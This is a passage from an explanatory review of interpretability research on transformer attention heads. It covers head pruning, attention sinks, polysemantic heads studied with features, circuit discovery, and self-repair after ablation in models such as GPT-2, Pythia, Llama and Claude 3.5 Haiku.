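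Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models may be undertrained for in-context learning. If that explains the surplus heads, models trained on much more text should have fewer of them, and the 70 percent figure from a 2022 model is a poor guide to current models.

If many heads are surplus, it may not matter much which ones are removed. *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing heads at random from a translation model and from BERT, each with 144 heads. Removing 60 percent of the translation model's heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15 points. Leaving only one head in every attention layer lowered it by 1.62 points for English–Russian and 1.03 for English–German. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent on average over four tasks.

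These numbers look more dramatic than those of Michel and colleagues, but Budhraja and colleagues trained the models further after every pruning, for 30 passes through the data in translation and 10 in BERT, which gave the remaining heads plenty of opportunity to take over lost functions. In BERT, the weights of the surviving heads all changed by similar amounts during this training, so no one group of heads seems to have made up for the loss.

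Budhraja and colleagues also deliberately pruned heads from the layers of a translation model that, according to Voita and colleagues' work, contain the most important heads. When they pruned half of the model's heads, a version that kept more heads in those layers scored 29.01, and a version that lost more there scored 29.35. When they pruned 60 percent, the version that kept more heads in those layers scored higher, at 28.99 against 28.78. Keeping more heads in the supposedly important layers therefore gave no consistent advantage.

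The experiment is good evidence that a translation model can manage with far fewer than 144 heads, but it is weak evidence about what the removed heads did beforehand, so a defender of the specialist view can answer it. Budhraja and colleagues compared layers but chose heads at random within each one, so they never specifically targeted the positional or syntactic heads. And a model that continues training can relearn a lost function. Location also mattered somewhat in BERT, where removing all the heads from the middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons.

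### How a head can have nothing to do

A surplus head often puts its attention on a sink, usually the first token, because the softmax makes its attention weights sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Pruning experiments do not show this behavior.

Suppose a head attends to names. It can attend to the first token, whose value vector is (0.02, −0.01), and to three words, whose value vectors are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1). None of the words is a name, so each gets a score of 0, while the first token gets 6. The softmax gives the first token 99.3 percent of the weight and each word about 0.25 percent. The output is (0.03, −0.01), which has a length of 0.03 and hardly affects the residual stream.

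If the first token also had a score of 0, every position would get 25 percent of the attention. The output would be a blend of three irrelevant words, (0.76, 0.25), about 28 times as long as the output with the sink. The sink keeps most of that blend out of the residual stream.

Suppose that in another text the first of the three words is a name and gets a score of 10. The name receives 98.2 percent of the attention, and the head writes (1.96, 0.00). The head has the same parameters in both cases, but it is idle on the first text and active on this one.

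For this to work, the first token has to be easy to find and its value vector has to be small. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model makes the first token easy to find. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first position attends only to itself and its attention output is a single value vector, while every later position averages several. The MLPs in the first two layers use this difference to turn the residual stream at the first position into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Later heads can learn keys that match that direction. They can also learn value matrices that map it to nearly zero, and in the examples that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plot, the sink tokens do have the shortest value vectors.

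In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention sink depends more on the first position than on the special marker that many models place at the start of every text. When Peng and colleagues left the marker out, the share of heads that gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention fell only from 93.7 to 89.4 percent. From the third layer on, the share was about 95 percent with or without the marker.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, the share fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent without the marker, and loss on ordinary web text improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because Mistral's heads can attend only to a window of recent tokens. In a long text, the heads lose access to the first token, so they need another way to switch off.

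*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. A head can attend most to the first token without being idle. For example, if a head puts 60 percent of its weight on the first token and 40 percent on a word whose value vector has length 2, that word adds a vector of length 0.8 to the head's output, which may matter a great deal.

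### Measuring what a head writes

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues arrived at their figure of 12 percent of heads that a model can spare on a given input by comparing several signs of idleness. They started with six measures:

- the average attention weight on the first token;
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens;
- the length of the first token's value vector;
- the average length of all the value vectors;
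- the length of the head's output at the last position;
- the average length of the head's output over all positions.

Dividing each of the six measures by its average in the layer gave six more scores, for a total of 12. The researchers tried a range of thresholds for each score on models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They recorded the largest share of heads they could zero while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original.

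Attention to the first token identified an average of 4.6 percent of heads as ones the model could do without, compared with 12.2 percent for the best of the other scores. The average length of a head's output relative to its layer was the best single score in 8 of the 14 models. The gap between first-token attention and the other scores was widest in the OLMo-2 models, where first-token attention found at most 2.1 percent and the other scores found 8.3 to 20.6 percent. These models often use a second token as a sink as well, which a measure of attention to the first token alone misses.

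The 12.2 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best score for each model after seeing the MMLU results. However, they could remove more heads on two commonsense benchmarks, 21.4 percent on PIQA and 14.5 percent on WinoGrande.

A more serious caveat is that some heads labeled "inactive" in this experiment still produced substantial output. To label 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU questions, the threshold had to include heads whose output vectors were up to 46 percent as long as the layer's average. The model could lose 19.5 percent of its heads with little effect on accuracy, so it could answer the questions without this output.

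Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions barely changed how the scores were distributed across heads, but it did change the share of heads that a model could spare. That share rose from 8.3 percent to between 19 and 21 percent in OLMo-2-7B and fell from 17.1 to 11.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can have similar distributions of scores and still differ in which heads have low scores, or in how much the later layers depend on those heads. Some of the difference may also be noise, since a small change in accuracy can move a model across the 1 percent limit.

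The share of surplus heads also shows no clear trend with model size. Among five Qwen2.5 models, it was 14.4 percent in the smallest (0.5 billion parameters), between 7 and 9 percent in the next three, and 11.0 percent in the largest (14 billion). The score distributions were similar from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters but different at 14 billion, which led the researchers to suggest that heads may specialize differently in larger models. Five models from one family are too few to show how the share of surplus heads depends on size.

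### Removing sink heads for good

Permanent pruning is a harder test because it removes the same heads for every input. Sok and colleagues scored each head by its average attention to the first token while the model processed MMLU questions. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the high-scoring heads left MMLU accuracy close to the original, whereas some of the low-scoring heads mattered. They then permanently zeroed the highest-scoring heads, except those in the first and last layers.

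At a pruning ratio of 25 percent, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the typical probability the model assigned to the actual next token fell by a factor of 2.7. Gemma-3-12B degraded less at the same ratio, with accuracy falling from 0.716 to 0.694 and perplexity rising from 10.2 to 13.6.

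Sok and colleagues do not define the ratio for heads, but their results imply that it is the share of heads removed in each layer. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, and 32 of the layers could be pruned. At 12.5 percent, the overlaps between the sets of heads that three methods removed are 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32. Removing one head from each of the 32 layers and averaging the overlap over layers gives fractions like these. On this reading, 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B means 8 of the 32 heads in each of 30 layers, or 240 of the model's 1,024 heads. The query and output weights of those 240 heads make up only about 3 percent of the model's 8 billion parameters.

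The distinction matters because the same ratio, counted in parameters, would remove far more of the attention. Sok and colleagues also tried to remove 12.5 percent of Gemma-3-4B's parameters by deleting attention layers and keeping every MLP. They had to delete 23 of the 34 attention layers, and average accuracy dropped from 0.648 to 0.331, close to guessing.

Perplexity rose much more than accuracy fell, partly because accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and the three others 0.1 each. If pruning changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, the model still picks the correct answer, but its loss on that answer rises from 0.36 to 0.92.

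Some of the rise may also come from using zero as the replacement value. Sok and colleagues suggest that sink heads produce nearly the same output on every input, and zeroing the heads removes that constant output too.

The models suffered more when they had to write out an answer. These are the results at a ratio of 12.5 percent, before and after pruning:

| Model | Multiple-choice average | Perplexity | School mathematics | Writing code |
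|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.669 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 0.491 → 0.445 | 0.366 → 0.329 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 |

Pruning an eighth of the heads in Qwen3-4B cut its mathematics score by nearly two thirds, although the results in the first column alone make those heads look dispensable.

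There are at least two possible explanations. The pruned heads may include some that the model needs specifically for mathematics. This is plausible because losing five heads can severely damage a model's arithmetic. Or pruning may make every step slightly less reliable. A 20-step solution succeeds 82 percent of the time if each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, but only 36 percent of the time if each has a 95 percent chance. The same drop in reliability would barely change the score on a multiple-choice test that reads off a single answer.

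### Why a prunable head may still be useful

Inferring that a head does nothing because the model can lose it is least reliable when the test data are narrow. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone who tested only on Wikipedia could discard a head that the model uses for code. In their own tests on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the set of inactive heads changed as a text grew longer.

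Even a broad benchmark can hide the loss of a narrow ability. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. If pruning cut a model's accuracy in one average-sized subject from 75 percent to 25 percent, the level of random guessing among four options, the model would get about 123 more questions wrong. Its overall score would drop by less than 0.9 points, which is within a 1-point limit. Pruning a head that matters only for a rare language or an unusual request could have no visible effect on the score.

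The choice of which heads to prune also depends on the data used to rank them. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on text from a different domain. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5 for both models, and the most important heads tended to be the same. This supports the top of the ranking, but pruning removes heads from the bottom, where the differences are small and easy to get wrong.

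Ye and Zhang (2026), in *PruneShift*, tested whole pruning decisions in this way. They took versions of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa that answer questions about a passage. Using the question-answering dataset SQuAD, they chose which heads or groups of MLP units to remove according to several pruning scores. They then compared each choice with a fixed alternative on questions from school textbooks. The score-based choice did better in four of the ten comparisons for heads and worse in six. For MLP units, it did better in three of ten, and the other seven were inconclusive.

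Ye and Zhang also proved that a pruning score can look almost perfect in validation and still lead to a bad choice. Imagine 100 possible sets of heads to remove. The best set leaves the loss unchanged, the second best raises it by 0.5, and the others raise it more. A pruning score ranks all of them correctly except that it swaps the first two. Its rank correlation with the truth is 0.99999, where 1 is perfect, but its top-ranked set raises the loss by 0.5. That gap could be any size without affecting the correlation. The proof covers a worst case and does not show that such errors are common. Still, anyone who prunes a model has to test the chosen set itself, on data not used to choose it.

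If a quarter of a model's heads were useless, good pruning methods should select the same ones. Sok and colleagues compared their method, which removes sink heads, with Wanda-SP, which ranks heads by the size of their weights and inputs. When each method removed 25 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 60 percent of their choices overlapped, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Removing the sink heads left higher accuracy (0.631 against 0.572), but Wanda-SP left better perplexity (10.75 against 20.55). Both sets therefore contain heads that contribute something, and which set looks more dispensable depends on whether the model is used to answer multiple-choice questions or to predict text.

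## The view that a single head is the wrong unit to study

Ablation and pruning both keep or remove a head as a whole. That makes sense only if heads and the model's functions match one to one. A third group of researchers doubts that they do, since one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one. A label based on a narrow task may also leave out something broader that the head does on ordinary text.

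Much of this work comes from the AI company Anthropic, where researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about neurons in MLPs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers describe MLPs in terms of learned "features" instead. They don't yet have an equivalent for attention layers, but they can use features to examine what a head does.

### Explaining attention with features

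An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find out why. They first write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the stream that corresponds to something recognizable, such as "the current token is a first name". A separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any position.

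Let the stream at the query position be $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and the stream at the key position be $\sum_j b_j v_j$, where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are feature directions and $a_i$ and $b_j$ measure how active they are. Leaving out the scaling factor, bias terms and whatever the dictionary fails to capture, the attention score is

$$s = \Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big) W_Q W_K^{\top} \Big(\sum_j b_j v_j\Big)^{\top} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(u_i W_Q W_K^{\top} v_j^{\top}\right)$$

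Each term on the right belongs to one pair of features, so ranking the terms by size shows which pairs produced the score. For example, a query position might have the features "about to answer" (activation 2) and "open bracket" (activation 1), and a key position might have "correct answer" (activation 3) and "year" (activation 1). If the QK circuit gives the pair "about to answer" and "correct answer" a strength of 1.5, that pair contributes 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. If the other three pairs have strengths close to zero, the head attends to this position because it holds a correct answer, and it hardly matters that the answer is a year.

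The same expansion works for the OV circuit. It splits the head's output into terms, each pairing a feature at the attended token with a feature the head writes and scaled by the attention weight. Summing these terms separately for each head shows how much of one feature's influence on another passed through that head.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A fairly small set of heads carried the letter B to the answer. These heads' attention scores came mostly from a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945, and the heads attended to that option more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this explanation by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

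The method explains the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits a head's query-key space into low-dimensional parts that each correspond to an interpretable kind of feature, such as a semantic category. Both approaches can be used without assuming that a head does only one thing.

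Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads describe a role on the prompt they studied. For example, when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended to "banana" if the stated color fit, and another set did so if the color did not fit. The same two sets distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". They seem to check more generally whether two things go together, though a researcher who had seen only the banana question might have called them fruit-color heads.

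### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by examining heads on a broad sample of text. Their interactive tool, also called HeadVis, shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and breaks its attention down into features. They used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that earlier work had labeled.

One of these was a "line-width" head in an early layer. In text with a fixed line length, it attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line width. On ordinary text, the same head does two other things. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In long words that are split into pieces, the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret"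 in "interpretability". These three behaviors account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

The three behaviors might still be a single behavior, since tokens that look different to a person can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's query, key and output vectors along the directions in which the vectors varied most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it implements several unrelated behaviors. A stronger test, which nobody has yet done for this head, would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviors and check whether together they reproduce the original.

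Even after identifying the behaviors, the researchers had missed that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They found this limit by putting different years into a fixed prompt. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed it.

A head can do several unrelated jobs and keep their results separate. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each result in a different direction, and later layers can read one without the others. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

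The second head had the label "answer selection" because it is one of the heads that pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers. Its query, key and output vectors formed a continuous cloud with no clusters.

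Different features drove the head's attention in each setting. For example, the "correct answer" feature was active in multiple-choice questions but not in the sentiment task. However, the head's key weights map several such features to similar directions, even though the features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. These features all mark some content as relevant, and the OV circuit then copies that content. For comparison, the features that the line-width head's weights place closest to a year feature are all about years.

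Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the answer-selection head has one general job, finding what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, the head is a reasonable unit to study, and the earlier label was too narrow.

The third head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues guessed from a few examples that it attends to the item that does not belong. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They called this "same-set suppression".

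The head's weights explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. The attention score is therefore lower when the city belongs to the country.

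On ordinary text, the behavior was much harder to recognize. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and others involved places from a single region with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Feature attribution showed that an earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries as replacements, the median weight was 0.27.

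The example fits same-set suppression, but nobody could have seen this from the tokens alone. The 98 percent figure therefore measures how well the hypothesis works on sentences written to test it. Luger and colleagues believe they have found part of what the head does with places. The case studies also give more evidence about where these heads attend and what they write than about how much the model depends on each behavior.

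### Jobs that several heads share

The same model's handling of line breaks is a clear example of heads sharing a job. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether the next word will fit on the current line. "Boundary heads" compare the number of characters so far with the width of earlier lines. Each attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, but the heads differ in how full the line must be.

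A single boundary head does not represent the number of characters left on a line precisely enough. The first head's output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so a later layer could not use it alone to determine whether a ten-letter word fits. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes the number of remaining characters across the whole range. When the researchers deleted the two-dimensional part of the residual stream that holds this sum, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break.

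Each boundary head still has a readable function of its own. A more serious problem for head-by-head analysis would be a function that makes sense only when one looks at several heads together. Researchers call this attention-head superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan demonstrated a possible case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, using small one-layer models that had to learn rules like these:

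- If 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4.
- If 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5.

A single head that attends back to 0 cannot write 4 for one rule and 5 for the other, because its OV circuit reads only the attended token, which is 0 in both cases. When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, each rule ended up spread over at least two heads.

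Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how two heads can handle many such rules with no error. The first head attends to the current token and always raises the score of the matching prediction. The second attends to 0 if it is present and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. With invented numbers, the effect on the score for 4 is:

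| Text | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 appeared earlier, current token is 1 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| No 0 earlier, current token is 1 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Someone who studied only the first head would conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. The second head, studied alone, would seem only to suppress predictions. The condition "if 0 appeared earlier" depends on both heads together. Trained models divide the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the rules. After this analysis, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description of their example.

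A job can have a natural unit that is not an attention head. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a modified attention block to reproduce the original block's behavior, with a penalty that favors sparse solutions. On toy data, each rule that the original block had spread over several heads ended up in a single head of the modified block.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute with 100,000 features for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information using any weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

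A function may also be spread across more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

These comparisons suggest that many functions don't correspond well to single heads, but they don't identify any function that several heads share in this way. Jermyn and colleagues called the single-head result a "moderate update" toward superposition. In 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

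### Attention patterns that pick out the wrong heads

If heads often do several jobs, a head may show the right attention pattern for a task without being important for it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how often this happens in three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The models had to do four tasks:

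- complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with the right name;
- give an end year later than a start year;
- continue a sequence such as the days of the week;
- recall which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu selected the five heads that most strongly showed an attention pattern one would expect to help, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives this change in percentage points, followed in brackets by the change after ablating five random heads from the same layers. The bracketed figures are averages over ten random draws, except in the last row.

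| Selected heads attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct name | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−0.5) |
| The wrong name | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |
| The start year | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| The current item of the sequence | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| The correct city | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

Attention patterns do not reliably predict the effect of removing heads. Removing some groups selected by their attention patterns does much more damage than removing random heads, most clearly for the start-year heads in Pythia. Removing other groups makes no difference or even improves accuracy. When Xu removed the five city heads from Pythia, accuracy rose from 49 to 86 percent. Removing any one of them alone also raised accuracy, by 13 to 23 points.

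Four of those five were mainly attention-sink heads and attended only secondarily to the city. Excluding sink heads from the selection worked in Pythia, where removing the top five remaining candidates lowered accuracy by 16 points.

In OLMo, the same filter selected five heads that had almost no effect. All five of the original city heads in OLMo were also sink heads, but three of them helped with the task, and removing them one at a time lowered the score by 6, 10 and 17 points. A head that usually attends to the first token can therefore also contribute to a task, so it may be a mistake to prune heads just because they look like sinks.

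Groups of heads also affect one another. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the heads that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, and the model began to prefer the wrong name. The first group looks useless or slightly harmful when only it is removed, but it clearly contributes when the second group is missing.

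As in the pruning experiments, removing heads can have an effect that accuracy barely reflects. Removing the start-year heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but the logit gap between valid and invalid years shrank by about 2, from 5.0.

The results cover only three models, each from one training run, and Pythia's city heads are the only clear case of heads that interfere with a task. The sequence task is a weak test in OLMo because all five selected heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. The other rows are enough to show that testing heads is still necessary, even though attention patterns can help narrow down which ones to test.

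### Different circuits for the same computation

Instead of relying on attention patterns, researchers can search directly for a circuit, a set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. The heads in that circuit are not necessarily the ones responsible for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a search finds the same circuit each time.

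The experiment used a copying task. The model received five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the tokens came from a single frequency band, with the bands ranging from fairly rare to very common words. A fifth condition mixed the bands. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

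The search starts with every connection between components and tests them one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from a corrupted input, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. In the largest model, about 3 percent of the 80,581 connections remained.

The circuits looked specialized by word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, rarer words had larger circuits. The difference in overlap was small, though. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37 percent of their combined connections, and circuits from repeated searches within a band shared 38 percent.

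Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those their search found for only one band. The average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on that band, whereas connections that did something specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

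Inserting the final-position residual stream from an example in one band into an example from another produced the same result. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two examples came from the same band.

Duplicate heads can lead a circuit search to find different circuits for the same computation. If heads A and B do the same thing, the search can delete A's connections without much effect, but must then keep B's. A small change in the inputs can reverse the order, so that the search deletes B's connections and keeps A's. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the different circuits perform the same computation.

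They also built a case with a real functional difference, because a test that never finds one would have produced the same result. They trained ten small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table when given another. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs.

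The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their combined connections, compared with 21 percent for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing, although it does not prove that the method would detect a naturally occurring difference in a large pretrained model. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, connections specific to one frequency band also helped almost equally with the others.

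In the study's largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of only 12 percent. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the same heads and MLPs, accuracy rose by 85 points. A list of heads can therefore appear to explain a behavior because it includes many connections that the search never selected.

### Heads that remain good units

The same study also provides evidence that individual heads specialize. Some kinds of head appear far more often than chance would predict in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. The odds of belonging to this shared part were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. Heads with the standard induction pattern were also overrepresented in every model above 70 million parameters, and in the largest model all 25 of them were in the shared part. Sink heads were underrepresented.

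The weights also support this reading. The induction heads were more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers were, as the two-step account of copying predicts. The heads that carry out these two steps appear repeatedly, even though many connections in a discovered circuit may be interchangeable.

Jermyn and colleagues got a similar result with features that could use any mixture of heads. The features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. The induction head that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a coherent function, although a broader one than copying exact repeats. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would for an exact repeat.

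This reply is strongest for copying, the task these heads are best known for. Makou and colleagues did not look for different functions within a head, so a head in the shared core could still have other functions on other text. In Xu's results for Pythia 1B, for example, one of the five heads selected for the start-year task is a clear induction head, while the model's strongest induction head is not among the five.

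## Does removing a head show whether it was needed?

All three views rely on ablation, but removing a head may do little damage even if the intact model depended on it. Later heads and MLPs change their outputs when the head is removed, which may restore some of the lost behavior. Another head may start performing the same function, or a component that had been counteracting the removed head may become less active.

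### Choosing the right name

Researchers first described this problem in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model finishes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

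The circuit they found has 26 heads and works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Two of them are induction heads, which here help to locate the earlier "John" instead of predicting the next word.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
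3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average, they put 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV circuit. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later identified all three as name-copying heads from their weights alone, but also found that they implement many other relations.

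Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but deletes the information about who gave what to whom. The margin fell by only 5 percent, although the model should fail if these heads perform the last step.

Several other late heads were now raising the score of the correct name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads had attended and copied much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and two had attended mainly to "John".

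The ablation also changed heads 10.7 and 11.10, two negative name movers, which attend to the correct name and lower its score. With the name movers removed, these two heads lowered the score less, and 10.7 even began to raise it. The drop was only 5 percent both because other heads contributed more and because these two subtracted less.

The name movers are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model, though the 5 percent figure alone could make them look surplus. Including the backups in the circuit does not fully solve this problem. Wang and colleagues required that the circuit and the full model respond similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The two did respond similarly when random subsets of heads were removed, but a targeted search found subsets whose removal made their margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

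### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* showed that dropout is not necessary by finding the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. The model was tested on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

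The experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far ablating the layer lowers that logit once all later layers have responded. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also removes input to later layers.

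In one example, ablating the heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs also lowered the answer's score less than before. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The shares from attention and MLPs changed with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from MLPs. These experiments ablated all the heads in a layer together, so they do not show how well the model compensates for losing a single head.

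Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablation reduces its contribution to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60 percent of the loss.

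Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and extremely noisy. It could restore almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, so multiplying ablation results by a fixed factor would not correct them. Rushing and Nanda point out that partial repair is less of a problem when looking for the most important heads, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Heads near the cutoff for importance are easier to misclassify.

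Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the new, smaller scale $S'$ magnifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

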